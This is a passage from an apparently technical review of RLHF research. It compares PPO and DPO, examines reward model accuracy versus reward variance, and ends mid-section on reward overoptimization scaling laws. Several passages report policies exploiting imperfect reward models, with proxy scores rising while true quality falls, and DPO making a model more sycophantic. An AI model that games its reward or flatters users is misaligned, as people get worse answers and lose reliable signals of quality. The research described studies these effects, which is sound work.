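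Ouyang and colleagues had earlier found a hint that larger reward models bring little benefit when they developed InstructGPT. Reward models with 175 billion parameters could reach a lower validation loss than those with 6 billion, but their training was less stable, which made them a poor starting point for the value model. In preliminary experiments, the 6-billion-parameter reward models led to equally strong policies.

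### Prompts for mathematics and code

PPO needs only prompts, so a developer who wants a model to improve at mathematics can give it more mathematics problems. Ivison and colleagues tested this with three prompt sets: the GSM8K training problems without their answers, mathematics prompts from various sources, and 20,000 random UltraFeedback prompts.

With the GSM8K problems as prompts and a 70B reward model, the best policy solved 62% of the GSM8K test problems, up from 46% for the SFT model. The gain over general prompts was 4 points, because the policy trained with the 70B UltraFeedback reward model and the full set of UltraFeedback prompts solved 58%.

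The new prompts did not help when the reward model was weaker. With the 13B UltraFeedback reward model, policies trained on mathematics prompts scored lower on GSM8K than policies trained on UltraFeedback prompts. The 13B reward model trained on mixed data and the 70B one trained on UltraFeedback also performed poorly with the mathematics prompts from various sources. A prompt can be relevant to the test but unlike the reward model's training data, in which case PPO trains the policy on unreliable scores.

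The team next tried to improve the overall score. They had Tülu 2 70B label the topics of prompts from UltraFeedback and two large collections of real conversations with chatbots. They took 20,000 prompts about mathematics and 20,000 about code, without selecting for difficulty, added them to UltraFeedback's prompts, and randomly cut the combined set back to 60,908. In each cell of the table, the first number is for UltraFeedback's prompts and the second is for the mixed set.

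| Reward model | GSM8K | Coding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 53.0 → 54.5 | 47.7 → 47.8 | 62.2 → 61.9 |
| 13B, mixed data | 51.0 → 50.5 | 46.8 → 43.8 | 61.6 → 60.9 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 58.0 → 56.5 | 47.3 → 48.4 | 62.8 → 62.4 |
| 70B, mixed data | 51.5 → 52.0 | 46.1 → 44.9 | 61.8 → 61.1 |

The overall score fell slightly every time, and even mathematics and coding did not reliably improve. UltraFeedback already contains a wide range of prompts, and the new ones replaced some of them. But this replacement can't fully explain the result, because training on all the prompts without cutting any brought no further improvement.

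### The Llama 3 runs

To see whether the results carried over, Ivison and colleagues repeated the main runs with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, using the same hyperparameters.

| Training | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Instruction following | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 58.6 | 56.4 | 59.2 | 42.6 | 61.3 |
| DPO | 56.2 | 55.6 | 71.4 | 50.4 | 64.1 |
| PPO, 8B reward model | 57.0 | 55.9 | 69.6 | 56.0 | 64.9 |
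| PPO, 70B reward model | 60.8 | 55.0 | 72.8 | 55.8 | 65.8 |
| PPO, 70B reward model, mixed prompts | 40.6 | 48.2 | 62.4 | 53.0 | 58.9 |

The paper's text describes DPO as better than PPO on Llama 3, but its table puts PPO ahead by 0.8 points with the small reward model and by 1.7 with the large one. The claim about DPO is probably a mistake, because the text also describes the trends as similar to those on Llama 2, where PPO did better. However, Interconnects reports that early attempts to use PPO with other base models had been less successful than with Llama 2, so it is hard to be sure.

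The last row is also odd. On Llama 2, the mixed prompts lowered the score by less than a point. On Llama 3, they lowered it by 6.9 points, to below the SFT starting point, and cut the reasoning score by a third. This looks more like a failed run than an ordinary effect of the prompts. Ivison and colleagues say only that mixed prompts brought no improvement. If the run did fail, the settings that worked for the other two PPO runs on Llama 3 did not work for a third with different prompts.

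### What the tuning runs found

The appendices describe several settings that the team had to tune, including β, for which they tried values between 0.01 and 0.05. With the 13B UltraFeedback reward model, the overall score dropped sharply as β got smaller. It dropped less with the 70B reward model, probably because a more reliable reward model is harder to exploit.

The best β also depended on the benchmark. The smallest β gave the highest win rates on AlpacaEval 2 but lower scores on GSM8K, so tuning β on AlpacaEval alone would have produced a model that is worse at mathematics. GPT-4 judges AlpacaEval and also labelled the data for these reward models, so a policy that follows the reward model closely is likely to score well on that benchmark. Lambert adds in Interconnects that the PPO models were still very long-winded, despite their high AlpacaEval scores.

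The best length of training also depended on the benchmark. When the team trained their best setup for three passes over the prompts, AlpacaEval 2 scores kept improving, but IFEval peaked about halfway through the first pass, GSM8K peaked at the end of it, and MMLU stayed flat. In other runs, training sometimes collapsed after the first pass, so the team settled on one pass.

Generating responses takes most of PPO's time and is more efficient in large batches. The team therefore tried generating responses to 512 prompts at a time, instead of 64, and taking eight gradient steps on them. Most PPO programs compute the value model's predictions and the policy's old log-probabilities once, before the first step. By the eighth step, the policy and value model have each changed seven times, so the stored numbers are out of date. Training became severely unstable because the value model did not learn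 fast enough to provide reliable advantages.

They solved the problem by recomputing these quantities before every step. PPO's clip then also has no effect, as with a single step per batch. Ouyang and colleagues had also taken eight steps per batch and had got good results, so the instability may depend on other settings.

| Prompts per batch | Responses per prompt | Training time | Overall score |
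|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 60 hours | 61.7 |
| 512 | 1 | 12 hours | 61.1 |
| 512 | 2 | 16 hours | 61.1 |
| 256 | 4 | 32 hours | 61.4 |

Ivison and colleagues concluded that fresh responses are worth the extra time and kept the smallest batch. The evidence is thin, since scores were only 0.3 to 0.6 points lower with larger batches, which is about the difference between the two UltraFeedback runs with the same setup. Training five times faster may therefore have reduced performance little or not at all.

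The full PPO pipeline, including the reward model, took about nine times as many hours as DPO. When both were trained on UltraFeedback, PPO scored 1.2 points higher. Switching DPO's training data from HH-RLHF to UltraFeedback raised its score by more than twice as much, with no extra training time.

Some of these findings may not hold elsewhere. They come from one family of SFT models, tested in English, and the main tables give one score for each setting. Updating the reward model with new comparisons of the policy's own responses might also have helped PPO, but Ivison and colleagues did not do this.

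### Why Tülu 3 used DPO for preferences

The Allen Institute team repeated the comparison with its next models. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) started from Llama 3.1 and tried PPO and DPO on UltraFeedback, using an early SFT model.

| Method | Settings tried | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | – | 55.7 |
| PPO | 2 | 54.5 and 55.5 |
| DPO | 1 | 55.2 |
| SimPO | 2 | 51.8 and 52.9 |
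| Length-normalised DPO | 6 | 46.8 to 57.3 |

Neither PPO nor ordinary DPO improved on the SFT model, although the same dataset had added 5.4 and 4.2 points to Tülu 2. Only length-normalised DPO did better. Its loss divides each response's log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

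In ordinary DPO, a response's implied score is a sum over its tokens. If training raises every token's log-probability by 0.01, a 400-token response gains 4β and a 100-token response gains only β. Dividing by the number of tokens makes both gains 0.01β, which should reduce the tendency to favour long answers. The best run used a β of 5, far above the usual values for DPO, because the division makes the scores smaller.

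The last row of the table shows that DPO needs tuning as well. With the same data and learning rate, length-normalised DPO scored 46.8 in one run and 57.3 in another that differed only in β and the number of passes over the data. That 10.5-point gap is much larger than any between PPO and DPO in either study. PPO was also tried only twice, compared with six times for DPO, so the table is not a fair basis for concluding that PPO is worse.

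Later in development, Lambert and colleagues compared PPO with DPO again, using a newer preference dataset. They used the same prompts for both, tried several values of β for PPO, and trained the reward model once without tuning it. PPO scored slightly lower than DPO. It took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took 4 hours on one, so PPO used 14 times as much machine time. They accepted that more tuning might have put PPO ahead, but decided that DPO was a better use of compute.

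This reverses the small lead that PPO had in the 2024 study. One reason may be the untuned reward model. Another may be that the Tülu 3 preference pairs included responses from the SFT model that DPO then trained. Lambert and colleagues found that including such responses improved DPO, which fits the evidence that much of PPO's advantage comes from training on the policy's own output. They did not run the comparison that would separate these explanations.

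Online DPO helped little here, although it should have had the same advantage. Lambert and colleagues ran it on mathematics problems, with a reward model trained partly on mathematics preferences. GSM8K scores hardly changed and MATH scores fell. The researchers did not explore the method much further, so this result is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments that favoured online training.

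New prompts were more useful for DPO than they had been in the earlier PPO experiments. The model improved as more different prompts were added to the preference data, but making more pairs from the same prompts brought no clear gain. New prompts may have helped DPO more because each came with new judgements from GPT-4o, while PPO relied on a reward model that had already been trained.

### Seventeen more reward models

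A year later, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues at the Allen Institute ran a larger test of reward models. Their paper, *RewardBench 2* (2025), introduced a harder benchmark in which the reward model usually has to pick the one good response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. To test whether benchmark scores predict how well a reward model works in use, they ran best-of-16 sampling with 113 reward models and PPO with 17, starting from the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 SFT model.

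The benchmark predicted best-of-16 results well, with a correlation of 0.87 between a reward model's score and the quality of the responses it picked. For PPO, the benchmark could identify poor reward models but not rank the decent ones. Reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies that performed similarly, at about the level of the Tülu 3 DPO model. Ivison and colleagues had found the same plateau with only four reward models.

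Some reward models with high benchmark scores produced much worse policies. Malik and colleagues traced this to two kinds of mismatch. One arose when the reward model and the policy were built from different models, for example when they built the reward model from Llama 3.1 Instruct and used it to train a Tülu 3 policy. Both descend from the same pretrained Llama 3.1, so a different SFT stage was enough to make the policy worse. Lowering β to 0.0325 did not help.

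A reward model also did badly when it was trained only on one preference dataset and PPO used prompts from another. The weak reward models in the 2024 study had failed in a similar way on unfamiliar mathematics prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the training recipe of a good reward model and apply it to their own SFT model, instead of downloading the top-ranked one.

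Their best PPO policy also beat the Tülu 3 DPO model, which scored 60.3 against 54.1 for SFT. This supports the view that PPO can beat DPO after enough work. But they picked that policy from runs with 17 reward models, several hyperparameter settings and many checkpoints, and with so many attempts, some of the best results will be due to luck.

Other benchmarks also predict PPO results poorly. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can adapt to individual users, compared benchmark rankings of reward models with the results of PPO. It reports rank correlations of only 0.03 and 0.14 for two earlier benchmarks of this kind, and 0.37 for its own.

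### From reward models to answer checks

Tülu 3 used PPO after DPO, but without a reward model's scores. Lambert and colleagues trained the model on about 30,000 prompts whose answers a program can check: GSM8K and MATH problems, and instructions with constraints such as a minimum length. A correct response earned 10 points and any other response earned none. They called this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

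The earlier GSM8K experiment discarded the answers to the training problems and scored the responses with a reward model, whereas Tülu 3 used the answers. The table shows the percentages before and after this stage.

| Model size | GSM8K | MATH | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 84.3 → 87.6 | 42.0 → 43.7 | 81.1 → 82.4 |
| 70 billion | 93.5 → 93.5 | 62.3 → 63.0 | 82.6 → 83.2 |
| 405 billion | 94.2 → 95.5 | 59.9 → 67.3 | 85.0 → 86.0 |

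The gains are modest. The average over all benchmarks rose by 0.4 points for the smallest model and 0.1 for the middle one. The largest model trained only on MATH problems, for just 75 steps, and gained the most on them.

Lambert and colleagues also tried adding a reward model's scores to the automatic reward. The results were noisier, and GSM8K scores were lower, than with the automatic reward alone. This suggests that, at least for mathematics, the reward model was a weak point in the earlier experiments. Training with the automatic reward still needed a KL penalty. When they lowered the penalty's coefficient, β, the policy moved further from its starting point and its average score over all the benchmarks usually dropped.

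The reward model's only remaining use was as the starting point for the value model, where it worked better than the DPO model. For its next family of models, a few months later, the institute used PPO with verifiable rewards on the smaller models and GRPO on the 32-billion-parameter one, according to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025). GRPO has no value model, so the largest model needed no reward model.

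The institute kept this order of stages in *Olmo 3* (2025), with SFT first, then preference training, then reinforcement learning. Outside researchers also followed it for *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model with DPO at β = 5, then ran GRPO for 450 steps with eight responses per prompt.

The preference data have changed more than the algorithm. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes how the Olmo 3 developers made 125,000 of their preference pairs without anyone judging the responses. They took the preferred response from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a model with 0.6 billion, assuming that the larger model usually writes the better answer. A GPT model judged the responses for another 125,000 pairs.

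The same paper found that, as a side effect of DPO, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 became more than twice as likely to agree with users sycophantically. The pairs made from a large and a small model contributed more to this than the judged pairs. The later stage of reinforcement learning with automatic checks did not undo the increase.

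## Why a more accurate reward model can train a worse policy

Ivison and colleagues raised a reward model's accuracy by almost 19 points without getting a better policy. Accuracy measures only how often a reward model ranks two responses correctly. PPO also uses the size of the difference between scores, and during training the reward model may score responses unlike those in the accuracy test.

### How high accuracy can go

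Ouyang and colleagues measured 72.4% accuracy for InstructGPT's reward models, almost the same as the 72.6% rate at which their labellers agreed with one another. A reward model may be able to exceed that agreement rate, even though it looks like a ceiling, because the model does not have to copy one labeller's mistakes.

Suppose a share p of labellers holds the majority view on a pair. Two labellers picked at random agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². An ideal reward model, which always predicts the majority's choice, agrees with a random labeller with probability p. If p is the same for every pair, 72.6% agreement means that p, and so the ideal model's accuracy, is about 84%. At the other extreme, labellers are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest. Then 45% of the pairs must be unanimous, and the ideal model's accuracy is 72.6%. The accuracy of InstructGPT's reward models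 was therefore somewhere between nearly ideal and 11 points below ideal.

The ceiling also depends on who does the labelling. A separate group of InstructGPT labellers, who produced none of the training data, agreed with one another 77.3% of the time.

### Reward variance

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied a property that accuracy leaves out. (Razin also led the separate 2025 paper that used Hamiltonian cycles.) For one prompt x, they define *reward variance* as

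$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}\big[R(x,y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\big(R(x,y)-\bar R(x)\big)^2\Big]$$

where R̄(x) is the average score of the policy's responses to that prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independently sampled responses. Reward variance is low when the reward model gives nearly the same score to all the responses that the policy is likely to write, even if it ranks them perfectly.

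Suppose a policy can give three responses to a prompt and gives the worst one most often. Reward model A ranks all three pairs of responses correctly, while reward model B gets one pair wrong.

| | Worst | Middle | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| True quality | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Model A's score | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Model B's score | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Gradient from Model A | −0.003 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 |
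| Gradient from Model B | −0.036 | −0.048 | 0.084 |

Model A's average score is 0.505, so its reward variance is 0.6 × 0.005² + 0.3 × 0.005² + 0.1 × 0.015² = 0.000045. Model B's average is 0.16 and its variance is about 0.08.

The last two rows assume that the policy has one adjustable number, a logit, for each response, and that a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The gradient of the average score for response i is then π_i(R_i − R̄). If we square these gradients and add them up, we get

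$$\sum_i \pi_i^2 (R_i-\bar R)^2 \;\le\; \sum_i \pi_i (R_i-\bar R)^2 = \mathrm{Var}(R)$$

because no probability is larger than 1. The length of the gradient can therefore never exceed the square root of the reward variance. When the variance is low, the objective is nearly flat, and no small change to the policy makes much difference to the average score.

After one gradient step with a learning rate of 1, Model B raises the policy's average true quality by 0.0086 and Model A by only 0.0007. Model B does this even though it wrongly lowers the middle response more than the worst one.

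Low variance also changes the final policy. With a KL penalty of β = 0.05, the formula for the optimal policy gives the best response a probability of 13% under Model A and almost 100% under Model B.

### Three theorems about speed

Razin and colleagues' first theorem applies to any language model that uses a softmax to produce its token probabilities. It gives a lower bound on the time training needs to raise the average reward on a prompt by a fixed amount, whether that reward is the reward model's score or the true reward. If V is the reward variance at the start of training, averaged over the training prompts, the time is at least a constant times $V^{-1/3}$. Cutting V by a factor of 1,000 makes this lower bound ten times as large.

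The proof shows that the higher derivatives are small as well as the gradient, so the policy takes a while to leave the flat region. A small gradient at the start would not prove this by itself, since the gradient could grow quickly once training began. Low variance guarantees slow training, but because the result is only a lower bound on training time, high variance does not guarantee fast training or better responses.

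The second theorem uses simpler policies, with a separate logit for each response as in the example. For any starting policy, there are perfectly accurate reward models that make training arbitrarily slow. Another reward model ranks almost every pair of responses wrongly but still improves the policy quickly, as long as the policy already writes a particular good response now and then. This reward model gives that response the highest score and ranks all the others backwards, so with 1,000 possible responses its accuracy is at most 0.2%.

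A more general version of the theorem shows that, at almost any level of accuracy, some reward models lead to fast training and others to slow training. Accuracy alone therefore does not determine how fast the true reward rises, but the theorem gives no reason to prefer an inaccurate reward model.

By the third theorem, the best reward model depends on the starting policy. Suppose a prompt has two equally good responses, one in prose and one in verse. One reward model gives the prose response a reward of 1 and every other response −1, and another does the same for the verse response. If a policy produces the prose response 20% of the time and the verse response one time in a million, its reward variance is 0.64 under the prose model and 0.000004 under the verse model. The prose model will therefore improve this policy much faster. If the two probabilities were swapped, the verse model would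 improve it much faster.

These theorems assume exact gradients and very small steps, and the last two prove only that such reward models exist, not how common they are in practice.

### Multiplying the scores

In this example, Model A's only problem is the scale of its scores, and multiplying them by 42 fixes it. Its reward variance then equals Model B's, and its ranking is still perfect. One gradient step now raises true quality by 0.029, more than three times as much as a step with Model B.

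Many training programs already correct for scale. Normalising the rewards or advantages over a batch cancels a uniform difference in scale between two reward models. The Adam optimiser, which Razin and colleagues used, has a similar effect because it divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients. Multiplying every score by 42 therefore mostly changes the balance between the scores and the KL penalty.

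Razin and colleagues also normalised the scores before comparing reward models. For each one, they sampled 10 responses to each of 500 prompts, subtracted the average of all 5,000 scores and divided by their standard deviation. The total variance of the scores is then 1, and it has two parts:

$$\text{total variance} = \text{average variance within prompts} + \text{variance between the prompts' averages}$$

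The reported reward variance is the within-prompt part, so after normalisation it measures the share of the total spread that lies within prompts. A reward model might give high scores to nearly every answer to an easy question and low scores to nearly every answer to a hard one. Its scores would vary widely overall but barely distinguish the answers to any one question.

This normalisation makes the comparison fairer but does not fully remove the problem of scale. The usual reward model loss only compares responses to the same prompt, so it hardly constrains the average score on each prompt. If those averages are far apart, normalising shrinks the useful differences between responses to the same prompt, which lowers the measured reward variance. Subtracting each prompt's average before normalising would avoid this.

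### Experiments with a known true reward

In the main experiment, an existing reward model, ArmoRM, provided the true reward in place of people. Razin and colleagues used it to relabel UltraFeedback. They then trained reward models on about 33,000 of the prompts and kept about 8,300 for training the policy, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters.

They trained five reward models, which differed in how many of their preference pairs contained the starting policy's responses. For a sixth, they multiplied ArmoRM's scores by 0.001 on half of the policy's training prompts. This kept every ranking but removed nearly all separation between scores on those prompts. They also trained a policy directly on ArmoRM's unscaled scores.

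All these runs used RLOO with two responses per prompt, because RLOO needs far less compute than PPO. The flat objective is a problem for both algorithms, but PPO's value model and normalisation could change the size of the effect.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses (%) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
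| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6 | 73.2 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6 | 75.4 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| ArmoRM, half of prompts shrunk | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |

The shrunk version of ArmoRM raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models. Early in training, using some of the learned reward models even raised ArmoRM's score faster than training on ArmoRM itself. This advantage was temporary, since the true reward levelled off sooner with the learned reward models and could eventually fall. Policies trained on the perfectly accurate reward models also reached a given true reward with a smaller KL divergence from the starting policy.

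After one epoch, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the rise in true reward, while both accuracy measures correlated negatively with it. An epoch here covers only half of the prompts, so this measurement comes very early in training, when speed matters most.

The table shows a reason to doubt the comparison between variance and accuracy: the five trained reward models rank in the same order on reward variance as on accuracy on the policy's own responses. Only the two perfectly accurate reward models can separate the effects of variance and accuracy, and one of them is artificial. Shrinking its scores on half of the prompts is close to training on half as many prompts, so the policy's slow progress is not very surprising.

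Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment with a smaller policy and several other changes. The next table gives the correlation of each measure with the rise in true reward. The last column uses the average of reward variance and the two kinds of accuracy.

| Experiment | Reward variance | Accuracy, policy's responses | Accuracy, UltraFeedback | Variance and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.83 | −0.28 | −0.51 | 0.94 |
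| Pythia 1B | 0.41 | 0.29 | −0.07 | 0.89 |
| Pythia 1B, SFT on UltraFeedback | 0.26 | 0.05 | −0.51 | 0.29 |
| Pythia 1B, different true reward | 0.39 | 0.26 | −0.18 | 0.73 |
| Pythia 1B, different normalisation | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.81 |

Reward variance predicts the true reward best in the main experiment. In the other four, variance alone predicts it only weakly, though it still predicts how fast the reward model's own score rises. Combining variance with accuracy works better in every row, but each correlation comes from only about six reward models.

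The last row is the most direct test of the scaling objection. Here the team divided each reward model's scores by the square root of its average variance within prompts, which makes this average the same for every reward model. The first theorem then gives them all the same minimum time. The original reward variance still had a correlation of 0.94 with the rise in the reward model's score, so scale alone can't explain the slow runs. But accuracy on the policy's own responses was now the better predictor of the true reward.

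One remaining cause could be that the reward model separates responses well on some prompts and hardly at all on others, which a single multiplier can't correct. In the shrunk version of ArmoRM, half the prompts would still contribute almost nothing.

Normalising each prompt separately, as the original form of GRPO does, would restore them. With two responses per prompt, one gets an advantage of 1 and the other −1, whether their scores differ by 2 or by 0.001. This helps when small differences are meaningful, but it turns a random difference between two equally good responses into a full-sized update. Razin and colleagues used GRPO only with public reward models, so they did not test whether it would help with the shrunk one.

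They tried multiplying all the scores by a constant, but this did not change the pattern of results. They suggest that a weak gradient estimated from a few samples may be mostly noise, which the multiplication amplifies along with the signal. Training reward models to leave a wider margin between good and bad responses might work better, and so might sampling more responses to each prompt.

### One reward model, several starting policies

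To test the third theorem, Razin and colleagues used four public reward models to train six starting policies with RLOO. The first row of the table gives each reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, and the other rows give the rise in true reward, averaged over three runs.

| | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 90.9 | 88.4 | 74.5 | 65.4 |
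| Pythia 1B, SFT | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, SFT | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Pythia 2.8B, SFT | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, SFT | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

The best reward model changes with the policy. RM-Tulu-V2-8B, from the Allen Institute, was clearly the best for the 1-billion-parameter Llama SFT model, despite its low RewardBench score. But RewardBench still had some value, since its top reward model came first for four of the six policies, although the differences in the last row are within the noise.

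RM-Gemma-2B shows why high reward variance is not enough to train a good policy. It had the highest reward variance for every policy, and the score it gave always rose the most during training. With the Llama 3.2 3B SFT model, that score rose by 0.870, about twice the rise with either GRM model, but the true reward rose slightly less than it did with the GRM models. RM-Gemma-2B's accuracy on the policies' responses was only 64–68%, against 70–76% for the other reward models, so its fast training moved the policy partly towards worse responses.

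When the team repeated the three smallest experiments with GRPO, RM-Tulu-V2-8B lost its lead on the Llama SFT model. All four reward models raised the true reward by 0.274 to 0.290, with overlapping error ranges. The best reward model may therefore depend on the algorithm as well as the policy.

### Two earlier studies of accuracy

*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) used PPO to train three sizes of T5, an older family of small language models, to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. Separate reward models scored relevance, factuality and completeness. Training these for between 2 and 5,730 steps produced reward models of varying accuracy. The policies did best on all three criteria with moderately accurate reward models.

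Chen and colleagues argue that the most accurate reward models made the policies overfit, while moderately accurate ones gave more suitable rewards. The rewards from the best-performing models were more variable on relevance and completeness, which resembles the argument about reward variance, but less variable on factuality. However, these figures describe rewards during training, not the spread of rewards among responses to one prompt.

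The study's design allows other explanations. The most accurate reward model for relevance reached only 69%, so "high accuracy" here means close to InstructGPT's level. The judges that evaluated the final policies were also reward models, with accuracies between about 70% and 78%. The best result came from searching over many combinations of reward model and training length. If ten reward models were equally good and differed only by chance, the most accurate one would produce the best policy only one time in ten.

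Accuracy also varied with the amount of training. Zheng and colleagues at Fudan found the opposite pattern, in which a briefly trained reward model with almost the same accuracy gave poor PPO results. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions come from one dataset and one type of reward model.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, varied accuracy in a more controlled way. They trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct on the same kind of data, but flipped a different share of the labels for each. They then used each reward model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect substitutes, which made 90 combinations. The policy also started from Llama 3 8B Instruct.

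For each combination, they measured how much of the possible improvement survived:

$$\frac{J^*(\pi) - J^*(\pi_0)}{J^*(\pi^*) - J^*(\pi_0)}$$

Here J\* is the average true reward, π₀ is the starting policy, π is the policy trained on the substitute reward, and π\* is the policy trained with the same settings on the true reward. A value of 1 means the substitute worked as well as the true reward.

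Accuracy had a correlation of 0.64 with this measure under PPO and 0.75 under best-of-N. The PPO figure means that accuracy accounts for about 41% of the variation in a straight-line fit, though Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak. They also found that reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies.

Part of the reason is the kind of mistake a reward model makes. Suppose its score equals true quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. Let d be the share of the variation in scores that comes from true quality. Wen and colleagues' equations then reduce to

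$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac12 + \tfrac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{d}$$

where π is the ordinary number 3.14. At 75% accuracy, half of an unusually high score reflects real quality, on average, and the rest is luck. At 60% accuracy, the real part is only about 10%. If all errors were of this kind, accuracy would be enough to predict how much of the reward model's score to believe. But in their best-of-N tests, some combinations lay far from the predicted curve, probably because reward models also make systematic errors, which optimisation can exploit.

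This design suits the question better than that of Chen and colleagues, because the team controlled the errors and looked at 90 combinations. But randomly flipped labels are a poor imitation of real biases, such as a preference for long answers. The PPO runs also had no KL penalty, so the policy had more freedom than usual to exploit the reward model's mistakes. All the models came from the same starting model, so the experiments can't show the effect of a mismatch.

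The two studies are more compatible than their titles suggest. Over a wide range of accuracy, more accurate reward models tend to produce better policies, but when reward models are similarly accurate, other differences between them can easily determine which one produces the best policy.

### Testing a reward model before PPO

For best-of-N, accuracy is the right thing to measure. The method uses only the order of the scores, so multiplying them all by 0.001 would not change its choice. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N. This also explains why Malik and colleagues could use *RewardBench 2* scores to predict best-of-16 results well, but not to rank the decent reward models by their PPO results. They found the same pattern with other benchmarks.

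A high benchmark score can be misleading if developers tuned the reward model to that benchmark. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among the top models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were correlated with worse results after RLHF. Malik and colleagues later found that scores on the original RewardBench and its successor agreed less for reward models trained by others than for their own, which may be a sign of such tuning.

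*RewardBench 2* includes one test of how far apart a reward model's scores are. Its "Ties" questions, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow, have several correct answers. The reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between correct and wrong answers should be larger than the gaps among the correct ones. A policy trained on such scores gains more reward by moving from a wrong answer to a correct one than by moving between correct answers. However, results on the Ties questions predicted best-of-16 performance less well than results on most other parts of the benchmark, and they still do not depend on the policy that the reward model will train.

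Wen and colleagues' results suggest changes to the accuracy test. For PPO, the most informative pairs contained a very good response and an average one, probably because PPO moves the policy towards high-scoring responses. For best-of-N, pairs of average and poor responses worked better. Using five responses per prompt instead of two raised the rank correlation with PPO results from 0.64 to 0.67, but most of this advantage disappeared when the team held the cost of labelling fixed.

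Wen and colleagues' results are less clear on whose responses to use for testing. Testing reward models on the policy's own responses gave a rank correlation of 0.65 with PPO results, against 0.61 for the original RewardBench responses, a difference smaller than the uncertainty. Razin and colleagues found stronger signs that using the policy's own responses matters, but their reward models differed in whose responses they were trained on, while Wen and colleagues' differed in label noise.

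The choice of test prompts has a clearer effect. When Wen and colleagues rewrote a growing share of them, the rank correlation between accuracy and PPO results steadily weakened. Even when both were measured on mathematics, accuracy had a correlation of only 0.15 with PPO's results, compared with 0.61 for best-of-N. They suggest that training on one kind of prompt also changes the policy's behaviour on others, which a test of separate pairs can't capture.

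Malik and colleagues' mismatched reward models may have failed for similar reasons. A reward model built from a different SFT model might separate the policy's responses poorly or overrate some of them. Measuring reward variance and accuracy on the policy's own responses could help distinguish these cases, but Malik and colleagues report neither for their PPO runs. Benchmarks from 2026 have not solved the problem, as the weak correlations in *Personalized RewardBench* show.

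A PPO user can measure both the reward variance and the reward model's accuracy before training starts. Razin and colleagues used 10 responses to each of 500 prompts, which takes far less compute than a full run. Only the accuracy requires labels, which can come from people or a stronger model. If the variance is low on many prompts, training is likely to be slow, and if the accuracy is low, faster training may not help. Both values are for the starting policy and can change as PPO updates it.

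## What larger models, more samples and longer training bring

Reward variance and accuracy can both change as PPO updates the policy. Tracking true quality through a whole run would take more human judgements than most teams can afford. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) therefore used a large reward model in place of human judges.

They worked at OpenAI, in the same setting as InstructGPT. They used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the *gold* reward model and treated its score as true quality. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it, always marking the response with the higher gold score as better, and held back a tenth of the pairs for testing. They trained *proxy* reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using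 PPO or best-of-N, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. One best-of-N example uses the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, the answer with the highest proxy score was "A sponge" (proxy 0.23, gold 0.48). With 100 samples, it was an answer about tornadoes (proxy 0.90, gold −0.34). With 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, which had a gold score of 0.55. That is higher than the gold score for the sponge, the correct answer, so the gold model's scores are imperfect too. The experiment measures how far a proxy departs from another model, which may differ from how far it departs from people's judgments.

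### Finding the peak

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against distance from the starting policy. For best-of-N, the KL divergence follows from N alone, as log N − (N−1)/N. It is 5.9 for 1,000 samples and 10.0 for 60,000. For PPO they estimated it during training. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold score:

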